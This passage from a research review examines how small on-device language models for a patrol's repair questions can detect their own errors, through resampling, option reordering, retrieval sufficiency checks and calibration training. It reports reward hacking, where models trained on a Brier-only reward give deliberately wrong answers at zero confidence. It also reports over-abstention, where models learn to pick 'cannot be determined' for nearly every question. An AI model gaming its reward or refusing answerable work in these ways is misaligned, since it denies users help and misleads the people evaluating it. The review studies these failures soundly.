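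Darshan and colleagues acknowledge that it is circular to sort errors by agreement and then test whether agreement detects them, so they also measured how much the full replies differed in wording and in meaning. The repeated errors were still harder to detect for every model and question set, although the gap was less than two-thirds as large.

Using a larger model does not solve the problem of repeated errors. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, Tan and colleagues found that errors that changed when the question was repeated became much rarer with size, while the number of repeated errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. In Mudgal's study, even the small Gemma 3 1B almost never changed its answer, though it got only 40 to 65% of questions right, so its semantic entropy never triggered a warning.

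Asking the same model again is particularly weak at catching common misconceptions. On TruthfulQA, *The Confidence Manifold* reports an AUROC of 0.58 for semantic entropy, because models state these misconceptions confidently. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) notes that semantic entropy was designed to detect arbitrary answers that change between samples, not every factual error. A repair myth that is common on the web would probably pass the check.

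### Several answers against one score

Repeating the question is worthwhile only if it works better than using the token probabilities, which the patrol already gets with a single answer. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (Mittal and Mittal, 2026) compared the two methods on 200 trivia questions, using two 3-billion-parameter models quantized to 4 bits.

| Signal | Sampled answers | AUROC, Llama 3.2 3B | AUROC, Qwen2.5 3B |
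|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Shared words | 5 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Contradictions between answers | 5 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Semantic entropy | 5 | 0.69 | 0.89 |

Semantic entropy did no better than token probabilities, and counting the words the answers shared did about as well. Counting words still requires the five samples, but not the second model that compares their meanings.

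The figures are very uncertain because Llama got only 12 questions right and Qwen only 5. The 95% interval for Llama's semantic entropy is 0.50 to 0.86. The low scores are suspicious, since Cacioli's models of 7 to 9 billion parameters got 48 to 63% of trivia questions right. The marking program may have marked many right answers wrong, as happened in the first versions of Cacioli's study.

Kapikiran and colleagues provide better evidence that extra answers can help. In their hybrid method, the model writes four answers, picks the best, and estimates the probability that it is true, minus the probability that the model gives to "none of the above". This method gave Ministral 3 3B its best AUROCs on academic and medical questions, 0.05 and 0.08 higher than P(True) on a single answer. On TruthfulQA, it did slightly worse than P(True).

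### Changing the order of the options

Asking the question in a different form can expose errors that repeating it would miss. Khan and colleagues showed their models each multiple-choice question with the options in the orders ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC, and averaged the probabilities each option received. Since every option appears once in every position, averaging largely cancels out a preference for a position.

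One question asked what would be most useful at home during a power failure. The 4-bit Qwen3 0.6B chose the option in position A all four times, so it picked the right answer, flashlights and extra batteries, only the one time it was in that position. But when the probabilities were averaged over the four trials, the right answer ranked highest at 0.38, and the next option had 0.24.

| Model | Accuracy, one order | Accuracy, four orders | ECE, one order | ECE, four orders | AUROC, one order | AUROC, four orders |
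|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B at 4 bits | 35.1% | 47.8% | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| 0.6B at 6 bits | 51.2% | 55.9% | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| 1.7B at 4 bits | 61.8% | 66.8% | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| 1.7B at 6 bits | 68.3% | 72.0% | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

The gain was largest for the model that quantization had damaged most. Its confidence from a single order was nearly useless, and averaging made it moderately useful. Counting how many of the four orders gave the same answer worked almost as well, with an AUROC of 0.65, and doesn't require probabilities. At 3 bits, where the 0.6-billion-parameter model was guessing, averaging left accuracy at 26% and AUROC at 0.52. Its ECE still fell from 0.51 to 0.05, because the averaged confidence dropped to roughly the level of a guess.

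Four orders take four passes through the model. Khan and colleagues tested whether the same effort was better used on more precise weights, measuring effort by the amount of weight data the computer has to read. Two passes at 4 bits read about as much data as one at 8 bits, but the single 8-bit pass was more accurate for both models (48.7% against 40.4% for the smaller and 67.0% against 64.8% for the larger). In four comparisons per model, they set two, three or four 4-bit passes against a single pass at higher precision. The single pass was more accurate in three and tied in the fourth. Extra passes were worthwhile once the weights had at least 6 bits. Two passes at 6 bits read less data than one at 16 bits and were 3 to 4 points more accurate.

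Confidence follows a similar pattern. For the smaller model, one pass at 8 bits had a higher AUROC (0.68) than four passes at 4 bits and used about half the compute. But if a patrol's laptop doesn't have enough memory for the 8-bit version, extra passes are the only option.

As with "none of the above", the software would have to collect candidate answers to an open question before it could reorder them.

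### Asking again with "I don't know"

Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Second Guess*, ask a model the same multiple-choice question twice, adding "I don't know" at a random position among the options the second time. If the answer changes, whether to "I don't know" or to another option, the software abstains. The method has no threshold to set and works without access to probabilities.

The check was tested on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, using 100 questions from each of four benchmarks. Without the check, about 40 of every 100 answers were wrong. With it, the software showed about 50 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and withheld about 9 right answers and 20 wrong ones. The share of shown answers that were right rose from 60% to 71%.

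Under the patrol's assumed losses (20 for a wrong answer, 8 for going without help and 1 for waiting for an analyst), the Second Guess check is useful only when the link is down. Its loss per hundred questions is then 638, compared with 805 for showing every answer and 800 for declining every question. When the link is up, its loss is 432, compared with only 100 for sending every question to the analyst.

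The models chose "I don't know" in only 2% of cases. Nearly all the abstentions happened because a model switched from one ordinary option to another. Inserting an option also moves some of the others to new letters, so Second Guess may work mainly as a reordering test. Aravindan and Kejriwal did not compare it with reordering the options alone, so it isn't clear whether the wording "I don't know" matters.

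The check withheld answers most often on hard questions. On a graduate-level benchmark, it cut errors from 62% of questions to 25%, but it also withheld 41% of the right answers. Overall, half of all wrong answers were repeated on the second attempt, although two attempts are too few to show that a model would never change its answer.

Asking the models to check their own answers was less effective, cutting errors only from 40% to 33%. The paper understates the gap between the methods because its combined measure, which is supposed to count both wrong answers shown and right answers withheld, equals the error rate alone for self-checking. The paper's other figures imply that self-checking withheld about six right answers per hundred questions.

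Aravindan and Kejriwal also fine-tuned two of the models on 8,000 to 10,000 questions from each benchmark. Before fine-tuning, abstaining when the entropy of the output tokens was unusually high reduced the combined measure by 3.7 points. Afterwards, it reduced the measure by only 0.6 points, because training had made the models more confident. Second Guess still reduced it by 8 points. Self-checking reduced it by 7.9 points, but almost all of this came from one model on one benchmark, where the error rate fell from 58% to zero. An army that fine-tunes a model on repair questions should therefore expect an entropy threshold set before training to stop working, while a check based on whether the answer changes may still work.

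### A different small model

Large comparisons suggest that a second model often shares the first one's false beliefs, even when its training was different. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined multiple-choice answers from 349 models on one leaderboard and 71 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second, compared with the 13% and 33% expected if they had picked wrong options at random.

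Models shared more errors when they had the same developer, the same architecture or a similar size, and when they were more accurate. Models from different developers are not necessarily independent. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. Some of the overlap may be unrelated to training, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others.

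Shared errors can make a vote among models less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model reached 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but there was no way to tell which one from the votes.

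Fortuna and Bertalanič found a modest benefit from combining different models. A group of five models with similar accuracy had an error 6.6% lower than the average for five groups that each used only one of those models. But the mixed group did no better than the group that used only the best of the five. None of 4,928 mixtures clearly beat the most accurate model, which had 20 billion parameters, and the average accuracy of a mixture's members predicted its error almost perfectly. If a laptop has room for either one 14-billion-parameter model or several smaller ones, the single model is probably more accurate.

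A second model may be more useful for checking the first model's answers than for voting on them. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error for only 9.6% of Qwen2.5 14B's self-consistent errors. This does not contradict Kim and colleagues, who counted only questions that both models got wrong. The overlap may be low because Llama is larger and could correctly answer many of the questions that Qwen got wrong.

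Tan and colleagues then had a second model read each answer and trained a probe on both models' activations. On Qwen2.5 7B's self-consistent errors on science questions, a probe using only the first model's activations had an AUROC of 0.825.

| Checking model | AUROC with both models |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.836 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.845 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.869 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.879 |

A 3-billion-parameter checker from another model family helps a little, and it only has to read the answer, not write its own. But most of the improvement comes from models too large to run on the patrol's laptop.

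### Time and battery

Khan and colleagues measure computing requirements in weight data and don't report running times, but these can be roughly estimated. To write one token, a computer has to read nearly all of the model's weights, about 4 gigabytes for a 7-billion-parameter model at 4 bits. Suppose the laptop reads 100 gigabytes per second, draws 30 watts while working and has a 60-watt-hour battery. It can then write at most 25 tokens per second, so a 100-token answer takes at least 4 seconds.

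| Check | Tokens written | Time | Energy | Questions per charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 100 | 4 s | 120 J | 1,800 |
| Five answers | 500 | 20 s | 600 J | 360 |
| Five copies, three rounds | 1,500 | 60 s | 1,800 J | 120 |
| Thirty answers | 3,000 | 120 s | 3,600 J | 60 |

These figures don't include the time to read the question or the use of a second model to group free-text answers. Comparing every pair of five answers in both directions takes up to 20 short runs of that second model. Mudgal's method used about 640 tokens per question, including the larger model's reply, compared with 2 to 120 for a single answer.

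Reordering and Second Guess take much less computation when the model replies with a single letter, because for each extra attempt it only has to read the question again and write one token. Software can also process several attempts together, reading the weights once for all of them. Khan and colleagues note that running four orders would then require reading no more weight data than running one, though the extra calculation would still use some power.

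Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty*, avoid repeated sampling on the device. They train a small additional model to predict, from the question alone, how much the main model's answers would vary. On trivia and academic questions, the small model detected errors about as well as repeated sampling did. Because it is trained on the variation between answers, it probably also misses errors that the main model repeats.

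A patrol could also save power by repeating a question only when the first answer's confidence is close to the threshold. If one question in five is repeated, the average energy per question falls from 600 joules to 216, and a charge lasts 1,000 questions instead of 360. Confident wrong answers would go unchecked, but asking five times would probably miss most of them too.

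## Do documents stored on the device help a model notice what it does not know?

A laptop can hold repair manuals and reports with facts the model never learned, which repeating a question cannot supply. Software can find relevant passages and add them to the question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. If no passage contains the answer, that could also prompt the model to decline. In tests, retrieval has this effect mainly when the passages are clearly irrelevant. When a passage comes close to answering the question, small models often answer anyway.

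### Finding a page without a network

Ren (2026), in *MAM-AI*, describes a system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar that runs entirely on an Android phone. Its developers split 87 medical guideline documents into 63,650 passages. A model with 300 million parameters converted each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the resulting store takes up about 275 megabytes. When a nurse asks a question:

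1. The same model converts the question into numbers.
2. The phone finds the three passages with the closest meaning.
3. Software adds them to the prompt.
4. Gemma 4 E4B, quantized to 4 bits, writes an answer that cites them.

This takes tens of seconds on a current phone.

In *Natural Language Interaction with Databases on Edge Devices* (2025), a model small enough to run on a local device turns a question about US Army sensor data into a database query, then puts the result into words. An empty result gives the software a reason to decline to answer, although a badly written query can also return nothing. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) point out in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* that a search by meaning always returns its closest passages. If the laptop has no manual for the patrol's truck, the search returns passages about other trucks, and the model has to notice that they are about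 the wrong vehicle.

Even good passages don't always improve the answers. In Ren's tests, the top three retrieved passages included a complete and specific one for 70% of queries. Yet on a set of clinical cases, the answers included 28% of the key facts with retrieval and 33% without it.

*Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (Pandey, 2026) reports worse results. Given a passage containing the answer, Qwen2.5 7B correctly answered only 14.6% of the questions it could not answer alone, and failed on 41.6% of those it could. But Pandey chose passages by searching for the words of the answer, so a passage might mention the right name without answering the question. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) used passages that annotators had linked to each question. Qwen2.5 7B and two other models of similar size answered 53 to 73% of the questions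 correctly, though these were a somewhat easier selection from the same two question sets.

### When the answer is missing

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines passages as sufficient if they support a plausible answer to the question. A page on why engines overheat is relevant to a question about an engine's temperature limit, but it is sufficient only if it gives the limit. In one test, people labelled the passages for 115 questions as sufficient or insufficient, and five models then answered the questions.

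| Model | Sufficient: right | Sufficient: declined | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: right | Insufficient: declined | Insufficient: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 1.6% | 14.3% | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 4.8% | 12.7% | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 11.1% | 3.2% | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8% | 4.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 73.1% | 19.2% |
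| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4% | 3.2% | 25.4% | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% |

Gemma, the smallest open model in this test, made the most errors when the passages were sufficient. When the passages were insufficient, it did no worse than some of the larger models, but there were only 52 such questions.

*Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) reports that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no passages and 66.1% with insufficient ones. The 10.2% probably covers a whole question set and the 66.1% only the questions with insufficient passages, so harder questions may explain some of the increase.

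Mistral 7B is the only model in the study that would fit on the patrol's laptop. It was tested on MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require several facts. For about 55% of them, the passages did not contain enough information to answer. Adding the passages raised Mistral's correct answers from 6.6% to 28.8%, but it declined fewer questions (11.8%, down from 29.8%) and still answered 59.4% incorrectly.

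More recent small models have the same problem. Chen and colleagues told 12 models, with 135 million to 32 billion parameters, to reply "unanswerable" if the passages lacked the answer. The models still answered 40 to 99% of the questions with insufficient passages. Qwen3 14B answered fewer of these than Qwen3 8B (40.7% against 61.3%), but it also refused more of the questions with sufficient passages (27.0% against 11.3%), so part of the difference came from refusing more often overall.

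Setiawan found almost the opposite. Three models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, quantized to 4 bits and told to abstain when information was lacking, answered at most 1% of questions whose passages didn't contain the answer. The kind of passage probably explains much of the difference. Setiawan removed all the useful passages, whereas Chen and colleagues often removed one of several necessary facts or used questions written to look answerable from the passage. Setiawan's software also forced every reply to include an explicit decision to answer or abstain. A patrol should expect more passages that seem relevant but lack the answer, because all its stored documents are about vehicles.

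Retrieved passages can still help a model notice what it does not know. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models on questions about features added to the game Minecraft after a stored copy of its wiki was made. On average, the models correctly responded that they did not know in 17.1% of cases without retrieval and 56.4% with five passages. One question concerned copper horse armor, and the passages listed only leather, iron, gold and diamond. Gemma 4 31B noticed that copper was missing and declined to answer.

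When the models could search again after judging the passages insufficient, the rate fell to 46.4%, while accuracy on answerable questions barely changed (68.5% to 69.3%). A laptop that keeps searching until it finds something usable may therefore lose some of the benefit. Larger models answered more accurately, but Thakur and colleagues found no significant link between model size and abstention.

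### Combining a sufficiency check with confidence

Declining whenever the passages are insufficient would throw away right answers. Gemma 2 27B got 38% of such questions right on HotpotQA, another set that requires combining facts. Joren and colleagues therefore combined two signals: P(True), based on 20 sampled answers, and a yes/no judgment of sufficiency from another model. They fitted a rule that can be written as

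P(right) = σ(a × confidence + b × sufficient + c)

Here "sufficient" is 1 or 0, and the weights a, b and c come from questions with known answers. Suppose they are 3, 2 and −2.5. An answer with a confidence of 0.8 then has an 87% chance of being right with sufficient passages and a 48% chance without them. At the patrol's 60% threshold for when the link is down, the laptop would show the answer only if the passages were sufficient. An answer with a confidence of 0.98 has a 61% chance even without sufficient passages, so it would just pass.

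At strict thresholds, combining sufficiency with confidence raised Gemma's accuracy on HotpotQA by more than 10% compared with confidence alone. The combination made no difference on MuSiQue, where Gemma got only 18.4% right and the fitted weight for sufficiency was zero. The model that judged sufficiency has 24 billion parameters, too many for the patrol's laptop.

Chen and colleagues built RINSE, a checker that would fit on the device and whose largest part has 1.5 billion parameters. It combines three scores: how well the passages cover each part of the question, whether any passage contains text that could be an answer, and whether a small model's activations indicate that the passages are sufficient together. In pairs of sufficient and insufficient cases built from the same example, RINSE scored the sufficient case higher 83.7% of the time, compared with 78.4% for a frontier model and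 54.0% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model that was simply asked whether the passages were sufficient.

The gain was smaller when RINSE decided whether the 12 models should answer at all. The share of questions they answered fell from 63.6% to 51.1% when the passages were insufficient, but also from 86.1% to 78.3% when the passages were sufficient. If we assume that all answers from sufficient passages are right and all answers from insufficient passages are wrong, the check would be worthwhile under the patrol's losses with the link down only if at least 29% of questions had insufficient passages.

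### Training with passages in the prompt

Another approach is to train the model to decline. Joren and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 2,000 questions with passages. For 400 questions whose passages were insufficient, they replaced the answer with "I don't know". After training, the model declined only 2.2% of MuSiQue questions, down from 11.8%. Other training can make a model too cautious. In Thakur and colleagues' tests, a tuned version of Qwen2.5 3B declined 89.3% of unanswerable questions, up from 35.7%, but attempted only 43.6% of answerable ones.

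Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CalibraRL*, tried to balance the two with reinforcement learning. The model writes 32 replies to each question and its five passages, software gives each reply a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded replies more likely. If c is the average probability of the tokens in an answer, the rewards are

right answer: 1 − ½ × (1 − c)²

wrong answer: −1 − ½ × c²

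"I don't know": q − ½

A wrong answer scores −1.41 at a confidence of 0.9 and −1.18 at 0.6, so the penalty is larger for more confident errors. The value q is the estimated probability that the model's answers to this question are right less than half the time. If the model declines in 24 of its 32 replies and gives two right answers and six wrong ones, q is 0.91 and each "I don't know" scores 0.41. If six answers are right and two are wrong, each "I don't know" scores −0.41.

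The results below, per hundred questions, follow from the published rates. Some rows don't add up to 100 because of rounding.

| Model and questions | Right / wrong / declined, before | Right / wrong / declined, after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, Natural Questions | 27 / 37 / 36 | 27 / 12 / 61 | 0.318 | 0.193 |
| Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | 51 / 24 / 25 | 61 / 15 / 24 | 0.147 | 0.133 |
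| Llama 3 8B, HotpotQA | 20 / 32 / 48 | 21 / 16 / 64 | 0.433 | 0.348 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Natural Questions | 34 / 46 / 20 | 31 / 24 / 46 | 0.444 | 0.266 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, TriviaQA | 58 / 26 / 17 | 63 / 15 / 21 | 0.239 | 0.172 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, HotpotQA | 26 / 35 / 40 | 26 / 19 / 55 | 0.513 | 0.338 |

Training cut wrong answers by 37 to 67%, and correct answers fell noticeably only for Qwen on Natural Questions. With the link down, training would reduce Llama's loss on Natural Questions from 1,019 to 733 per hundred questions, below the 800 it would incur by declining them all. Its loss on HotpotQA would be 821, still above 800.

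The more elaborate rewards were not always better than simple ones. When Llama was trained with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, its right answers exceeded its wrong ones by an average of 21.9 per hundred, almost the same as the 21.8 with CalibraRL. Qwen did better with CalibraRL, averaging 20.9 against 15.4 with the simple reward.

ECE covers only the questions the models answered, and those answers became more accurate, so the lower ECE also doesn't mean the models became less confident. For Llama on Natural Questions, accuracy on answered questions rose by 26 points but ECE fell by only 0.125, so the model's average confidence probably rose.

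Much of the benefit carried over to other question sets. Llama trained on TriviaQA had a surplus of 9.7 right answers per hundred on Natural Questions, compared with 14.4 when trained on Natural Questions itself and −9.1 before training. On HotpotQA, the corresponding figures were −1.4, 5.1 and −11.6. Training on TriviaQA therefore produced about 80% of the gain from training directly on Natural Questions, and about 60% for HotpotQA. But all three sets pair short factual questions with Wikipedia passages, so moving to repair manuals would be a much larger change.

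This training also builds the decision to decline into the model, with rewards that use a fixed accuracy level of 50%. To apply a stricter standard while the link is up, the patrol would still need a separate threshold on the token probabilities.

### The right page of the wrong manual

Setiawan edited one passage to support a wrong answer and placed it among four others that didn't contain the correct answer. The three small models were told to abstain when information was lacking, but they answered 41.6% of the questions on average, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted error. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the share of questions they answered only to 37.8%.

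Nothing else in the passages contradicted the error, so a model could detect it only from memory. The rate fell to 13.3% when each model was asked the question again without passages and declined to answer if it confidently gave a different answer. But the models then answered only 33.4% of the questions that had good passages, down from 79.3%.

An error-free manual can still mislead if it is for a similar vehicle rather than the one in use. Suppose the patrol drives the B version of a truck, but the laptop holds only the manual for the older A version. The soldier asks, "Coolant is at 108 °C. Can the truck go another forty kilometres?" The search finds page 214, which lists 110 °C as the limit for continuous driving. The laptop replies that the truck can continue and cites the page. The B version's limit is 104 °C, so the patrol ruins the engine by driving on.

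The citation is real and the answer matches it. The model is likely to give "110" a high probability because it is copying the number from the cited page. Asking again retrieves the same page and probably produces the same answer. A sufficiency check may also pass, because the page contains an answer to the question as typed.

If the question names the B version, the model might notice the mismatch, but it might still treat the two versions as equivalent. Thakur and colleagues describe how GPT-OSS-120B correctly declined a question about the game's Sulfur Cube, then answered it after a further search found a passage about Magma Cubes. A safer remedy is to label every passage with its vehicle and search only the passages for the truck the patrol is driving. If the laptop has no B manual, that search returns nothing, and the software can decline to answer.

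### What a citation lets the reader check

If the manual is stored on the laptop, the soldier can open page 214 without a connection and check whether the number and unit are right and whether the answer left out a condition. Ren gives the example of a passage on magnesium sulfate that lists three reasons to withhold or delay the drug. A nurse who opened that page would see the reasons even if the answer didn't mention them.

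The soldier can also compare the vehicle named in the manual with the truck's data plate, which would reveal the error here. This takes much less expertise than judging the temperature limit. But the page can't show that the manual is out of date or that hot coolant is a symptom of another fault. Ren's system also stores a checksum for each document, a short code computed from the file, which can confirm that the device has the version the developers tested.

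Software can do some of the reader's checking by withholding any answer whose numbers do not appear on the cited page. This would catch an invented limit, but not the 110 °C taken from the wrong manual.

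## Can a small model be trained to decline?

Kalai and colleagues argue that models learn to guess because most tests give no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, an answer with probability p of being right earns p points on average and abstaining earns 0, so even a wild guess never lowers the score. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. On the tenth, "I don't know" could still score below a passable answer containing invented facts.

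### A score that makes declining worthwhile

Kalai and colleagues propose penalizing wrong answers. For a chosen threshold t, a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −t/(1 − t). If p is the probability that an answer is right, the average score for answering is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t). This is above 0 only when p > t, so the scheme turns Chow's rule into a test score. A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1, 75% gives 3 and 90% gives 9.

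The test should also state the penalty in each question, because the penalty determines how sure a model has to be before answering. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tried this with GPT-5 and three other frontier models on 4,326 short factual questions. The models abstained more often as the stated penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four still scored below zero, so they would have done better to decline every question.

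Moon found that small models respond even less to a threshold in the prompt, so they would have to learn this behaviour in training. In its post on the subject, OpenAI rejects the idea that only larger models can avoid making things up, and several groups have since tried to train small models to decline.

### Teaching a model to state its chances

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built the penalty into the training of Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, using reinforcement learning on mathematics problems.

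The most direct version of this training failed. For each problem, the researchers drew a random threshold, stated it in the prompt and set the penalty for a wrong answer to match. The trained model declined about equally often at every threshold, and too often even when a wrong answer carried no penalty.

A second version worked much better. The model states a confidence c with every answer, and software declines the answer later if c is below the user's threshold. The reward is the average score over all possible thresholds. To keep penalties from growing without limit, the researchers rescaled the scores to 1 for a right answer, 2t − 1 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. When all thresholds from 0 to 1 are equally likely, the average works out as

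right answer: 2c − c²

wrong answer: −c²

If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence c, the expected reward is 2pc − c². This is highest when c equals p, so the model no longer gains by overstating its confidence. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, stating 0.7 gives an average reward of 0.49, while stating 0.95 gives only 0.43.

The third version takes its confidence score from the critic, a second network that learns during training to predict the model's reward. A patrol's laptop would have to run both the model and the critic.

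Wu and colleagues tested the resulting models alongside 2025 frontier models on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard competition problems. They measured calibration error with a smoothed version of ECE that doesn't depend on bins.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 29.1% | 0.632 | 0.715 |
| Trained only for right answers | 36.1% | 0.560 | 0.786 |
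| Trained to state its confidence | 39.5% | 0.177 | 0.902 |
| Scored by the critic | 38.7% | 0.061 | 0.881 |
| o4-mini | 52.7% | 0.164 | 0.738 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.4% | 0.431 | 0.699 |
| GPT-5 | 68.0% | 0.160 | 0.706 |

After training, the small model ranked its answers better than any of the frontier models did, without losing accuracy. With only 100 problems, the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap in AUROC is large.

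The paper's main measure makes the small model look stronger than it is. Averaged over all thresholds, declining multiplied the ratio of right to wrong answers by about 2.2 for the small model and 1.2 for GPT-5. But GPT-5 started from a much higher ratio and still gave about 2.6 right answers for each wrong one, compared with 1.5 for the small model.

The model trained on mathematics did less well on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. Its AUROC rose from 0.561 to 0.704, and its calibration error fell from 0.821 to 0.459. Wu and colleagues call this error comparable to those of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, but only Gemini's is close, at 0.451. Grok 4's was 0.307, and GPT-5's was 0.098.

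The model also got only 5.8% of these questions right, while its average stated confidence must have been around 50%. With a threshold of 50%, it showed a right answer or withheld a wrong one on 54% of the questions. Of the other 46 in every hundred, at most 6 were right answers withheld, so at least 40 were wrong answers shown, half as many as before training. But under the patrol's assumed losses with the link down, those 40 errors alone would add up to a loss of 800, the same as declining every question.

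Wu and colleagues conclude that calibration is a skill that carries over to new subjects, but only the ranking of answers carried over, and only to some extent. The confidence levels did not, so an army would still need graded repair questions to recalibrate them.

They also trained a version that states its confidence in each step of a solution, which could let a laptop highlight one doubtful step in a repair procedure. Nobody had to mark individual steps for training, because the researchers took the lowest step confidence as the confidence of the whole answer and rewarded it according to whether the final answer was right. The AUROC for individual steps on BeyondAIME rose from 0.617 to 0.788.

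### Rewards that favour wrong answers

A badly chosen reward can make a model well calibrated but useless. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared rewards for three models of about 2 to 4 billion parameters. One reward was the Brier score alone, which gives −(1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one, where c is the model's confidence. The highest possible reward is 0, and a model can always get it by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting a confidence of 0.

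Qwen2.5 3B learned to do this. Its accuracy fell to 0.03% or less on all four sets of questions, and a logarithmic score had the same effect. Late in training, models sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, which gives an ECE of 0 if none of those replies counts as right.

Adding a point for each right answer can remove the problem, depending on the weight, k, of the penalty for miscalibration:

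right answer: 1 − k × (1 − c)²

wrong answer: −k × c²

A model that states its true chance of being right then earns, on average,

p − k × p × (1 − p)

With k = 1, the reward that Wu and colleagues used, this average equals p², which rises with p, so an answer that is more likely to be correct always gets a higher average reward. The same is true of CalibraRL, which uses a weight of one half. With k = 2, the average is 2p² − p, which is negative whenever p is below 50%. The model then gets a higher average reward by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0.

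The next table shows Qwen2.5 3B's accuracy on questions about supplied passages, after the researchers had removed two passages at random from each question.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Right answers plus Brier score, k = 1 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Right answers plus Brier score, k = 2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Brier score alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

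The relative loss with k = 2 was greatest on hard questions, as the formula predicts. The formula is less reliable at predicting when a loss will occur. With the same reward, accuracy fell almost to zero on one set of mathematics problems and hardly changed on another. An army that trains a model this way should therefore check the model's accuracy on hard questions as well as its calibration.

### Models that decline too much

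Developers can also put examples of declining into the training text. In *What the Abstention Option Measures*, Rath (2026) did this with SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters. The examples made up 1 to 7% of the training text and came from a test of social bias. The test asks which of two people did something when the passage doesn't say, so "unknown" is the right choice.

Rath then gave the model 2,376 science questions, each with four options that included the right answer. In a second run, he added a fifth option, "Cannot be determined", which was never right.

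| Training | Accuracy with four options | Accuracy with the fifth option | Chose the fifth option |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% | 14.0% |
| Ordinary examples only | 76% | 76% | 3.2% |
| 1% examples of declining | 77% | 34% | 63.0% |
| 2% examples of declining | 68% | 13% | 85.4% |
| 7% examples of declining | 75% | 4% | 95.4% |

The model trained with 7% unanswerable examples still answered 75% of questions correctly when it had no option to decline, but it had learned to choose the fifth option, declining, whenever it was offered. Pairing each unanswerable example with an answerable version of the same question didn't fix this, because the model still declined 36.4% of the time.

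With the same pairs, a student model trained on a larger model's replies chose the fifth option on 98.6% of questions. Its accuracy on the plain four-option questions also fell sharply, to 34%. Showing the examples in several formats kept the model from habitually choosing the fifth option on other science questions, but it also stopped declining the questions it had rightly declined before.

Some very small models decline most questions even without extra training. On a harder set of science questions, the 360-million-parameter SmolLM2 chose "Cannot be determined" 93.4% of the time and OLMo-2-1B 58.8%, while Gemma 2 2B chose it only 6.1% of the time. If a patrol's software gives the model a list of faults that ends with "cannot tell", the model could choose that option for almost every question. Such a model would get a nearly perfect score on a test made up only of unanswerable questions,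 so the army needs to include questions the model should answer.

*PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) found a milder version of the problem in free-text replies. The benchmark has more than 60,000 terms and names that don't exist, such as a conference called "Methods in Intelligent Human". Jung and Gonen made them by recombining pieces of real ones, then kept only those that never appear in a collection of 2.3 trillion tokens of text.

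Llama 3.1 8B treated invented items as real in 7.3% of its replies, Qwen2.5 7B in 9.1%, Mistral 7B in 33.9% and Gemma 3 12B in 73.3%. But the models that did best on invented items also tended to decline more questions about common, real ones, so part of their advantage probably came from declining more readily in general. Most models still declined far more often when the item was invented, so they could distinguish the two to some extent.

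Across six models, wrong replies were also less common when the models were asked whether something existed (16.2%) than when they were asked what it meant (33.4%). A soldier who misremembers a part's name may therefore get a safer reply by first asking whether the part exists.

Training for a specialist subject had mixed effects. Google's medical model MedGemma 4B accepted 47% of invented medical terms, compared with 90% for the general model of the same size. Two specialist versions of Mistral 7B did worse than the original, with acceptance rising from 67% to 76% for medical terms and from 64% to 90% for legal ones. An army that tunes a model on repair manuals should test whether it accepts invented part names.

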